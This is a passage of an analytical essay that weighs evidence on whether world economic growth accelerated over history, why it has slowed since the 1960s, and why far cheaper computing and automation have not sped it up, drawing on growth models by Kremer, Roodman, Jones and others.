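Estimates of early incomes are partly derived from the theories they are supposed to test. DeLong noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. He used that relationship to estimate incomes from population growth as far back as one million BC. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from an era when people were escaping Malthusian conditions, so it may not hold for the long era before, when they still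 lived under them. DeLong's method has average income rising from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that it fell from $467 to $453.

Roodman relies on Maddison instead, but has to fill gaps in the data. He sets income at $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and assumes income moved in step with population between Maddison's dates. As a result, average income in his series falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe.

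He checked whether errors in the early data could change his result. When he lowered all the output figures by up to 63%, cutting the oldest the most, the median date moved from 2047 to 2050. Raising them in the same way moved it to 2043. But this check shifts all the early figures in the same direction. An error at only one date would make growth look faster on one side of that date and slower on the other, which could create or hide an acceleration.

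### Two curves through the same points

The table shows how much can depend on one date. It combines the population figures Kremer used with the incomes Roodman uses for 10,000 BC, AD 1 and 1500. The 1800 figure is based on the assumption that people were no richer than in 1500, so it is probably a little too low. All amounts are in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars.

| Date | Estimated output | Yearly growth until the next date | Hyperbola | Two steady rates |
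|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1.6 | 0.039% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| AD 1 | 79 | 0.074% | 30 | 125 |
| 1500 | 241 | 0.25% | 331 | 241 |
| 1800 | 510 | 2.3% | 1,405 | 274 |
| 2019 | 73,600 | – | 73,600 | 73,600 |

The hyperbola has a b of 0.55, passes through the output of 2019 and reaches infinity in 2047. The other curve grows by 0.044% a year until about 1830 and by 3% a year afterwards. The estimated growth rate nearly doubles after AD 1, which suggests that growth accelerated before the industrial era. But if output in AD 1 was $125 billion instead of $79 billion, the growth rate was the same before and after that date and did not rise until 1500.

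HYDE's range for the population of AD 1 corresponds to output of $20 billion to $139 billion. Both curves fall within that range, so the estimate that is supposed to show the ancient acceleration is too uncertain to distinguish between them.

Both curves miss the estimate for 1800. The hyperbola gives nearly three times the estimate, and the curve with two steady rates gives little more than half of it. World population more than doubled between 1500 and 1800, so growth had clearly picked up before Britain industrialised. Random shocks could explain why the economy fell below the hyperbola, and a transition spread over several centuries would fit better than a sudden one in 1830. If both adjustments are allowed, five data points are too few to tell which curve is right.

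Even so, growth is much faster now than before 1700, which is as well established as anything in long-run economic history. If the figure for 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten, average growth up to 1500 would be 0.02% or 0.06% a year instead of 0.04%, and the economy now grows at least 45 times faster than even 0.06%. The disputed claim is that growth rose more or less steadily for thousands of years before 1700.

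### Removing the industrial revolution from the data

Garfinkel tested the disputed claim that growth was already accelerating before the centuries in which everyone agrees it did. He fitted the growth equation to population data like Kremer's, starting with the early figures from 10,000 BC onwards and gradually adding later ones. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. He could not rule out a constant growth rate until he included data from around 1750.

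The result changed when Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, as Kremer had in some of his tests. Now b was significantly above zero for most of the record. But this depended largely on one observation, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, which covers the beginnings of farming. When Garfinkel removed it, he again found no acceleration until roughly the industrial revolution.

He also showed why a good fit to the whole record proves little. If the world had no growth at all before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards, a regression on its data would still produce a b well above zero, because growth is faster in the years when the economy is large. Kremer's high estimate of b is therefore consistent with either a long acceleration or a single jump. This seriously weakens the evidence from his regression, but not from his comparison of isolated regions, which doesn't use growth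 rates over time.

Kremer's theory doesn't guarantee hyperbolic growth either, because a higher β, meaning that ideas get harder to find faster, lowers its loop strength, b = λ − β(1−α). Garfinkel found that more recent data on a key parameter could change the theory's prediction. Roodman cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts β at 3.1 for the United States since 1930. If λ is 1 and α is 2/3, b is 1 − 3.1/3, or about −0.03, and growth would slow very slightly instead of accelerating. But applying this estimate to all of history requires the big assumption that ideas about irrigation in 3000 BC got harder to find at the same pace as ideas in modern laboratories.

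Garfinkel looked for better evidence in archaeology. Researchers can estimate past changes in a region's population by counting remains, such as charcoal and human bones, from different periods and correcting for the tendency of older remains to disappear. Most of the graphs show a large burst of growth lasting a few thousand years or less, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. Growth during these bursts was often about as fast as the usual estimates of growth from AD 1 to 1500. In many regions, population then levels off or falls.

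Bursts and plateaus do not look much like a smooth hyperbola. But Garfinkel read the published graphs and summary statistics without analysing the underlying data. He also thought there was about a one in three chance that these data series were nearly useless for deciding the question.

### The replies

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong number. Garfinkel's hypothesis was that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so b = 1. But any b above zero means acceleration, and Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism. His interval for b, −0.2 to 0.5, rules out the simple version of Kremer's model but includes both no acceleration and quite strong acceleration. Because the data are so noisy, his failure to find a trend is weak evidence that there was none.

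Christiano, who had argued in 2014 that growth accelerated for most of history, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He used simple arithmetic to check whether the growth rate could have been constant. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, then at the same rate it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before. The usual estimates imply a rise of only about fiftyfold, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period.

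Christiano showed that an error in the population estimate for AD 1 could undermine this argument. If the population was larger than historians think, and output only doubled between then and 1500, a constant rate implies growth of about a hundredfold over the previous ten thousand years, which is close enough to fiftyfold given the quality of the data. Christiano found errors of this size entirely plausible and accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to rely on.

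Christiano drew a different conclusion from this than Garfinkel did. Without those figures, he argued, we should favor whichever account was more plausible to begin with. A model with three growth rates and two transition dates has more numbers to adjust than a hyperbola, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano thought it still fitted the period after 1500 badly, although this is the only period with fairly good data. He also distrusted the archaeological counts, because people who change how they live leave different kinds of remains, so a sudden increase in charcoal may not mean that the population grew suddenly.

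The argument from simplicity counts somewhat against Hanson's phases, but less against a single gradual transition. Garfinkel replied that if the industrial revolution was a transition lasting several centuries, there is no reason to expect two clean exponentials during it. The period after 1500 was also unusual because ships carried maize and potatoes from the Americas to Europe and China, where farmers could grow them on land that suited neither wheat nor rice. Much of the population growth in those centuries may have come from this one event, and we can learn little from it about how strong the loop normally is.

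An equation with a few fixed numbers also seems unlikely to describe foragers, medieval farmers and factory workers equally well. Foragers who move around cannot accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on plants for nearly all their energy, as food for people, feed for animals or fuel for fires, which limited how much each person could produce. Garfinkel thinks such differences matter at least as much as mathematical simplicity, and he leans towards a single transition. His position is reasonable, but it rests more on judgement about how economies work than on the growth data.

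### Why Britain?

Most economic historians seem to share that judgement, partly because the industrial revolution was so local. China had about thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced in many respects, so if more people simply meant more inventions, it should have industrialised first. Yet Garfinkel reports that historians see little technological progress there in the same period.

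In the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation of the difference, expanding trade created a boom in England, especially in textiles, and pushed up wages. High wages made it profitable to replace workers with machines, and cheap coal made the machines affordable to run. In countries with low wages and expensive fuel, the same machines would have lost money. Once English firms were building and improving them, profits from invention funded more invention, and growth that had depended on trade became self-sustaining. On this account, the feedback loop existed earlier but was too weak or too costly to keep going until conditions in England pushed it past a tipping point.

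Christiano gave the contrast less weight. He argued that by 1700 both Europe and China were more developed than any earlier society, and that China might well have industrialised within a few more centuries. In a model like Roodman's, random variation of about 500 years is normal, so one region industrialising before the other isn't surprising. Garfinkel answered that Chinese growth at the time came mostly from new crops, new farmland and larger markets, with few signs of faster innovation.

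Kremer's theory is poorly suited to predicting which country would industrialise first. People borrow ideas from their neighbours, so the relevant population is everyone who shares those ideas, which is why Kremer treated the whole Old World as one region. The theory can explain why industry appeared there rather than in Australia, but not why it appeared in Lancashire. Allen's account of why it began in Lancashire might be correct even if population growth made an industrial revolution increasingly likely somewhere.

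An abrupt change in one industry or country can also be hard to see in gross world product, so smooth world growth does not rule one out. Anton Howes, another economic historian, commented that a huge improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might have had a negligible effect on total output, because nearly everyone worked in farming. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of cotton spinning in the 1780s.

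### If growth jumped only once

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has used the long acceleration to argue that growth could become explosive this century. In a note on Cold Takes, he considers what he would have to give up if Garfinkel were right. His best guess is that the record fits acceleration reasonably well but ambiguously, perhaps because growth sped up gradually in some periods while others look more like separate phases. If better data refuted the acceleration, the projection that output is on course for infinity this century would lose its basis.

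Karnofsky thinks most of his case would hold even if growth jumped only once. Economic models in which machines take over all research and production imply explosive growth whether or not growth accelerated in ancient times, so history is only supporting evidence for them. And anyone who treats slow, steady growth as a law of nature still has to explain the industrial revolution. This is a convincing reply to people who think growth cannot change much, because even a single jump shows that it can.

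Karnofsky also suggests that Hanson's phases could replace the hyperbola as a way of extrapolating, since they too point to a dramatic change within about a century. This argument is weaker, because Hanson's forecast depends on a regular sequence of jumps, and Karnofsky himself sees no strong reason to expect one. If the industrial revolution removed a particular obstacle, such as the dependence on plants for energy, then another jump requires another removable obstacle. The scarcity of human labour might be one, but we can't confirm that from the growth record before 1900.

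Even people who accept that past growth was hyperbolic disagree about what the curve predicts. Korotayev finds that simple functions describe the growth of complexity on Earth surprisingly well over billions of years. He interprets the date at which these functions reach infinity as a turning point, after which development slows for a long time. Growth has so far moved in the direction he describes, although it stopped accelerating several decades before that date.

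## The slowdown since the 1960s: an exception or the new rule?

According to the historical reply, the past sixty years or so are a pause in a long acceleration. Anyone can defend a failed trend by calling the years in which it failed an exception, so the reply needs a reason for setting this period aside, ideally a cause we can observe separately from growth itself.

### Growth by decade

The table shows average yearly growth up to 2024. Output per person comes from the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*. Total world output is world output per person multiplied by the population counts in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

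| Period | World output | World population | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 1970–80 | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1980–90 | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 2000–10 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 2010–19 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2019–24 | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

World growth fell by two percentage points between the 1960s and the 1980s, then stayed close to 3% for thirty years. The economist Jim O'Neill (2020) instead found a small rise, from 3.3% in the 1980s and 1990s to about 3.5% in the next two decades, and credited it almost entirely to China. The two sets of figures probably differ because they weight countries differently. The World Bank series uses market exchange rates, which make China's and India's economies look smaller than a comparison based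 on local prices would.

Growth has been lower again in the 2020s. In January, the World Bank (2026) said the decade was on track to be the weakest since the 1960s. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2025) had already forecast average growth of 2.5% for the 2020s up to 2027. Lichtenberg (2026), in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’*, reports that the bank has since cut its forecast for 2026 from 2.6% to 2.5%. He lists the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, inflation, high interest rates and a new conflict in the Middle East among the causes. These have little to do with how fast people invent things, so the latest dip is weak evidence about the feedback loop.

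### The frontier stopped accelerating much earlier

Growth for the world as a whole peaked in the 1960s, when population was growing by 2% a year and Japan and much of Europe were catching up with American technology. Catching up can raise world growth for decades even if the leading countries keep inventing at the same speed.

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the country has been at or near the frontier throughout. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* plots this on a scale where constant growth appears as a straight line, and from about 1880 the data follow a line of 2.0% a year. Jones's 2024 slides, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, extend the chart to 2020 with the same result. Growth was strong in the 1960s, but the charts show no visible acceleration that ended then.

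At the frontier, the period that Christiano set aside in 2014 as a brief exception of "50–75 years" has lasted at least twice that long. Growth of 2% a year for 150 years raises output per person nearly twentyfold, or more than four doublings, yet the growth rate is no higher at the end than at the start.

The line also makes a recent slowdown hard to see. American output per person grew by 2.4% a year from 1960 to 2000 but by only 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2024. The 2008 financial crisis explains part of the difference, but growth after 2010 was also below 2%. If growth at the frontier has departed from its long-run rate, it has slowed.

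### Output stopped turning into people

In *1960*, published on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander draws on conversations with Christiano to explain why the acceleration ended. He argues that Kremer's loop could keep speeding up only while extra output led to a larger population.

Alexander suggests that in England technology began to grow faster than population around 1650, as it eventually does in Kremer's full model, and people became richer. Later they also chose to have smaller families. Worldwide, women had 5.3 children on average in 1963 and 2.2 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World*.

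Machines replaced some of the missing workers. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, so output could keep growing without a matching rise in population. But machines didn't replace the ideas for new technology that those workers might have had. Societies could still use their wealth to train more researchers by sending more people to university, but that moves people out of other work and has to stop at some point.

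This explains why the loop weakened, but its timing doesn't match the fall in growth. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, world output growth fell by 2.0 percentage points, and slower population growth accounts for only 0.2 points of that fall. A shortage of young inventors could not have caused the rest either, because children born in 1970 did not start work until around 1990. When population growth did slow substantially, after 1990, growth in output per person rose slightly.

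Population size is also a problem for Alexander's account. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology depends on how many people there are, not on how fast their number is rising. World population rose from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.1 billion in 2024, so by this model technology should now be advancing 2.7 times as fast as it was in 1960. Smaller families can explain why the growth rate did not rise even more. To explain why it did not rise at all, Alexander's account also needs ideas to have become harder to find.

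### Why steady growth needs more researchers

Jones's research equation supplies this missing part. With λ set to 1, R for the number of researchers and φ in place of 1 − β, it is

dA/dt = δ · R · A^φ

The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if they make new ones harder to find because people have already found the easiest ideas.

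Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ · R / A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, the denominator is constant, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing exponentially forever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. To keep the growth rate steady, the number of researchers must grow 1 − φ times as fast as technology.

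Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research produces growth in the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) estimates that φ is about −2 for the United States, because the number of researchers has multiplied since the 1930s while total factor productivity, the usual measure of technology, has grown no faster. Ideas have become harder to find in semiconductors too, though much more slowly.

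When φ is −2, the number of researchers must grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. The table compares three economies that start with the same technology, the same number of researchers and growth of 1%. They differ only in how the number of researchers changes afterwards.

| Yearly change in researchers | Researchers after 70 years | Technology after 70 years | Growth rate of technology then | What happens in the long run |
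|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 8 times the start | 2.0 times the start | 1.0% | Technology doubles every 70 years |
| 0 | Same as the start | 1.46 times the start | 0.32% | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| −1% | Half the start | 1.36 times the start | 0.20% | Technology never passes 1.59 times the start |

In the first economy, technology doubles in 70 years. Each further percentage gain is then eight times as hard, but there are also eight times as many researchers, so growth stays at 1% a year. Someone who saw only the growth rate might think 1% was the natural pace of invention, although maintaining it takes an ever larger research effort.

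The model also limits how fast human researchers could ever have made the economy grow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) adds machinery and buildings to a model of this kind and finds that long-run growth in output is proportional to population growth, which is capped by how fast people can reproduce. If capital accounts for a third of production and φ is −2, output grows 1.5 times as fast as population. Even if the world's population grew at Somalia's current rate of 3.24% a year, output would grow by about 5% a year. With φ at 0, it would grow by about 8%, still far below the 30% that counts as explosive.

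### What happens if the population shrinks

The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s. If the number of researchers then falls with it, the third row of the table applies. New ideas keep arriving, but more slowly each year, and technology approaches a ceiling. Living standards do not fall in this simple model, because a smaller population can still use everything its ancestors invented. But total output can fall. If the number of workers also halves in 70 years while technology rises by 36%, it drops by about a third.

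*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a related model in which faster population growth also raises long-run productivity growth, but in one case technological progress compensates for a falling population. Whether that could last depends on φ, which measures how strongly past discoveries help new ones, and at a φ of −2 it does not last.

The number of researchers need not fall as soon as the population does. Jones points out that China and India have many talented people who never had the chance to do research, and that barriers have kept women from becoming inventors. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) likewise suggests that better education and wider opportunity could keep ideas coming. These changes could sustain growth for decades, but not indefinitely, because the share of people who do research cannot exceed 100%.

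Training researchers better has a similar limit. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of education would make researchers much more productive than untrained ones, but the next generation would be no more productive than the last unless it studied for longer. For better training to replace growth in the number of researchers, people would have to learn faster in proportion to how much their parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do.

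### Other explanations for slower growth

Jones attributes about a quarter of recent American growth to workers' education and skills, and only about 20% of growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from a larger share of people doing research around the world and from better use of workers and resources. Most of these gains can happen only once. After a country sends nearly all its children to secondary school, for example, it can't repeat that increase.

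This undermines the idea that 2% is the natural growth rate of a frontier economy. If the one-off gains ended and population's contribution stayed the same, growth would fall to about 0.4% a year. On Jones's account, frontier growth has combined a small, lasting contribution from population growth with a series of temporary gains that happened to keep the total fairly steady. People who use the 2% record as a default forecast are assuming that new temporary gains will keep arriving.

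The shift from goods to services is another possible cause. Factories have become more productive faster than hospitals, schools and restaurants. As goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services, so the slower sector has more weight in the average. If productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, and goods fall from 60% of spending to 30%, overall productivity growth falls from 2.2% to 1.6%, although neither sector has slowed down. Part of the measured decline may be an error, since statisticians find it hard to measure improvements in services such as medical care.

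Another explanation is that few inventions as important as those of 1870 to 1970 remain to be made. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that many of that century's gains could happen only once. After telegraphs and radio had raised the speed of communication to nearly the speed of light, nobody could raise it much further. The writer Magnus Vinding adds that electric motors, pumps and power lines already work at around 90% efficiency.

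Such examples show that particular technologies have limits, but not how much progress is left overall. A heat pump that keeps a house 10°C warmer than the air outside now supplies about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, while the theoretical maximum is about thirty. Inventors also replace old technologies instead of only improving them, so the invention of the aeroplane, for example, did not depend on a more efficient steam engine.

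None of these explanations easily accounts for a sharp fall in the 1970s, because schooling, spending habits and the supply of large inventions all change gradually. The oil crises and the end of Europe's and Japan's rapid catch-up fit the timing better. The causes of the fall from 5% to 3% may therefore differ from the reasons growth has not started accelerating again.

The explanations for the slowdown also have different implications for future growth. If growth slowed because the number of researchers could not rise fast enough, machines that do research might speed it up again. Such machines would help less if the world has already made most of its large inventions. If services are holding growth back, much depends on whether machines can do the work of nurses and teachers in addition to that of scientists.

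### Counting by years and by doublings

The slowdown from 1960 to 2024 takes up only about 0.5% of the time since 10,000 BC. But world output grew almost ninefold in those 64 years, which is 3.1 doublings. Going by the long-run estimates that Roodman uses, the slowdown accounts for a larger share of the doublings since 10,000 BC than of the years.

| History counted from | Share of the years since 1960 | Share of the doublings since 1960 |
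|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.006% | 15% |
| 10,000 BC | 0.5% | 20% |
| AD 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 1800 | 29% | 42% |

Vinding argues that doublings of output are a better measure than years. A theory of accelerating growth predicts how the growth rate changes as the economy gets larger, so each doubling tests it, however long the doubling takes, while a century in which output hardly changes barely tests it. By his reading of DeLong's estimates, world output also doubled about three times between 600 BC and 1715, and growth was clearly faster at the end than at the start. He finds no earlier run of three doublings over which growth slowed, and takes the recent slowdown as weak evidence that the era of rising growth rates is over.

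The size of the prediction error supports him. At Roodman's estimated loop strength of 0.55, 3.1 doublings should have more than tripled the growth rate, but it halved. World Bank figures imply a loop strength of about −0.4 between the 1960s and the early 2020s. Starting from the 1980s and stopping before the pandemic gives a value close to zero, so neither period shows acceleration.

One reader of Alexander's post suggested that the break was partly a product of the graph, which measured time backwards from 2020. If the axis ends in 2050 or 2100 instead, the recent points crowd together and a straight line passes close to them. But a hyperbola that reaches infinity later still doesn't fit the growth rates. With a loop strength of 0.5 and infinity in 2100, growth should have nearly doubled, from about 1.4% in 1960 to 2.6% in 2024. It actually halved, from 5.1% in the 1960s to roughly 2.6%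 in 2024.

Vinding's claim that the slowdown is unprecedented is less secure. If the population of AD 1 was larger than the usual estimates, though still within their range of error, the growth rate may have been constant from 10,000 BC to 1500, a period in which output doubled about seven times. Three doublings without acceleration would then not be unusual. But this does little to support the historical reply, which depends on growth having accelerated in ancient times.

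A better objection is that the three recent doublings were not independent tests. They all happened within one lifetime, under the same fall in birth rates, so a single cause could have affected all of them. Some steps in the feedback loop also take a fixed number of years. A child needs at least twenty years to become a researcher. That delay mattered little when the economy took a thousand years to double, but the economy now doubles in 23 to 28 years, so the feedback through population hardly has time to work before the next doubling ends.

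So doublings are the right unit for judging whether a larger economy has grown faster, and by that measure the historical reply has failed for a substantial part of the record. They are less useful for judging whether the cause is permanent. If one broken link caused all three slow doublings, repairing it could end the slowdown, however many doublings it had lasted.

### Is the exception explained or only excused?

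Demographers' birth counts, which don't depend on data about economic growth, show that people in richer societies stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The timing is also suggestive, because families in rich countries began to shrink around 1880, early in those countries' period of steady 2% growth. If the same change happened more slowly in poorer countries, that could explain why world growth peaked later.

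The claim that ideas get harder to find is less independent. Jones's estimate for the whole economy is based on research effort rising while productivity growth did not, so using it to explain why growth did not rise is partly circular. Separate studies of individual technologies also support the claim, but the one on semiconductors finds a much smaller effect than the aggregate data do. Schooling, services or poor measurement might account for some of the difference.

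The historical reply therefore partly justifies treating the years since 1960 as an exception. They are poor evidence about a loop in which output produces more researchers, because that loop was no longer working properly. But the same explanation implies that the slowdown will not end by itself. In Jones's model, frontier growth will fall below 2% once the temporary boosts run out, unless there is a new source of researchers.

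AI could provide that source if it can replace human researchers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. On the demographic account, growth can accelerate again only if AI replaces researchers or people start having much larger families again. AI that only helps researchers may raise growth for a time, but the number of people would still limit growth.

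Replacing researchers with machines might not be enough to make growth accelerate. With φ at −2, each doubling of technology makes further progress eight times as hard, which would have cancelled out even the old feedback loop between population and invention. If each doubling also made every machine twice as productive at research, the number of machines would still have to more than quadruple each time for growth to speed up.

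## Computers: vastly cheaper calculation without faster growth

Computers do the calculating, storing and searching that clerks, engineers and scientists once did by hand, and nearly every industry now uses them. No other tool for mental work has spread so widely or become so cheap. If cheaper mental work were enough to make growth accelerate, computers should have accelerated it by now.

### A hundred million times the power

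A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to a figure quoted in the blog Conversable Economist (2026). If people in 1970 had been told of this increase, few would have guessed that American growth would stay at about 2% a year.

A rise of that size takes about 27 doublings, or one every two years for half a century. American output per person rose about 2.6-fold between 1970 and 2024, which is fewer than one and a half doublings. Computing prices fell about as fast as computing power rose. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* assumes that the price of computing halves every two years. At that rate, a dollar's worth of computing today would have cost more than $30 million fifty years ago.

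Computing still accounts for only a small part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tracked the share of income in American private business that goes to the owners of computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Businesses bought far more computing, but its price fell so fast that they spent a smaller part of their income on it.

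This small share limits what better computers can add to growth. If an input accounts for 2% of costs and becomes 35% more productive each year, it directly adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth. Those are roughly the figures in Hanson's model, where ordinary computers account for about 40% of technological progress. So computers may have contributed a lot even though growth did not rise. Jones suggests that electricity, engines and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

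Nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without computers. But even if Jones's suggestion is right, computers at most kept growth steady at 2%, which is much less than many enthusiasts expected. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that computing will transform the economy, conceded in a 2024 book that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes him calling this one of the "great economic mysteries of the past decade".

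### Do the statistics miss the gains?

Perhaps computers did raise growth, but statisticians failed to count it. Search engines, online maps and video calls cost their users little or nothing, so they add little to GDP, although many people would pay a lot to keep them.

Official figures record much of the improvement in computers themselves. Total factor productivity in the American computer and electronics industry grew by 12.8% a year between 1987 and 2017, according to Jones and Tonetti. In private business as a whole, it grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. The gains that statisticians miss are therefore more likely to be in how people use computers than in how firms make them.

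Those missing gains would have to be very large to hide an acceleration. If American output per person had really grown by 4% a year since 1970, it would have risen more than eightfold, and the statistics would now omit over two-thirds of everything the country produces. Free digital services would have to be worth about twice as much as everything Americans pay for, including housing, food and medicine. Even to cancel out the slowdown since 2000, actual output would have to be about 30% higher than measured output.

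Statisticians missed some of the benefits of earlier inventions too. A course of antibiotics costs far less than most patients would pay to stay alive. If statisticians have always undercounted growth by about the same amount, it was always faster than the figures show, but it still did not accelerate. Mismeasurement explains the missing acceleration only if it has become much worse, and that is hard to check. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows signs of AI-driven growth, leaves out unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular estimates of it. The lab plans to add estimates from its own GDP-B project.

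Benefits that GDP misses also add little to a feedback loop, because enjoying a free video does not give people anything to invest in a factory or a laboratory. Free software that researchers use can contribute, but its benefits should eventually show up in the products they develop. Computers have probably improved people's lives more than GDP indicates, but mismeasurement is a poor explanation for why growth did not speed up.

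### Weak links

A better explanation is that computers improved only some of the tasks that production requires. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, arguing that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Kremer published a related theory, the O-ring theory, in 1993, the same year as his population model. He named it after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Better engines or computers would not have saved the shuttle, because it also needed working seals.

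Jones and Tonetti build the idea into a model of the whole economy. In its simplest form, they combine the outputs of separate tasks into total output Y like this:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are weak links, meaning that each limits total output however cheap the others become.

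When σ is 1/2, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …. In an economy with two tasks and two units of each, Y is 1. Making ten times as much of the first task raises Y to 1.82, and even an infinite amount would raise it only to 2. The first task accounts for half of all costs at the start, but its share falls towards zero as it becomes abundant. Computing's share of income likewise fell after 2000 as its quantity soared.

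Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms can replace labour with capital, most of which estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model this elasticity should be higher than σ, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks.

Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a task costs $10 by hand and $20 by machine, and the machine gets cheaper every year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $10, so it saves nothing at first. The savings come later, because the machine keeps improving while the worker would have improved very little. On this account, automation raises productivity mainly by moving work to machines, which improve faster than people do.

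### How much past growth came from automation

To measure this effect, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth includes workers getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity, such as better products. The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of machines and other capital. It measures how much of the work machines do, weighted by cost.

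In American private business since 1950, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and the capital share averaged 35%. Multiplying the two gives about 1.3 points a year, so automation accounts for essentially all of the 1.2% growth. They therefore estimate baseline growth at −0.1% a year at most.

They also estimated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. Productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. The tasks that machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvements would hardly have mattered, and the capital share would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%.

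Better machines make the tasks they do cheaper, so those tasks shrink as a share of the economy, but automating new tasks raises the machines' share. If the two effects roughly balance, growth can stay steady for decades even as machines improve rapidly and take over most of the work.

The estimates depend heavily on one unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. According to its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, each year taking over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

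If the true pace was half that, the method shows only that machines improved at least 0.1 points a year faster than people, and other causes could explain nearly all past growth. The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation in 1950 eliminates at least 57% of productivity growth when σ is 0.1 and makes productivity fall when σ is 0.5. The two economists label the paper preliminary, and its results have changed with revision. In February they put automation's contribution at around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Automation seems to have contributed a great deal to growth, though the estimates of its exact share seem unreliable.

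### What unlimited software would be worth

Suppose AI made every task that software now does infinitely productive, at no cost, and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti use the same model to calculate that output would rise by only about 2% if σ is 1/2.

The calculation starts from the share of spending that goes to the improved tasks, which they call s. In a competitive economy, each task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets in the formula for Y. When a task becomes infinitely abundant, its term in that sum falls to zero because the exponent is negative. The remaining terms add up to a fraction 1 − s of the old sum. Raising this fraction to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the new level of output relative to the old one:

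new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If s is 0.02 and σ is 1/2, this is 1/0.98, or a gain of 2%. The gain roughly equals the software share only because σ is 1/2. The table also shows the result for all human mental work, which Jones and Tonetti assume accounts for half of labour income, or a third of GDP.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited mental work (33% of GDP) |
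|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

These results show why infinite productivity in one task need not produce infinite output, but they are weak evidence about what AI would do.

The formula holds every other input fixed, but if machines did all mental work, the people who had done it could take other jobs. Suppose they all moved into the remaining physical work, doubling its workforce, and did it as well as the existing workers. With σ at 0.3, the model then gives a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. This assumption is generous, since people who did mental work may be worse at physical work, but it shows how much the result depends on displaced workers staying idle.

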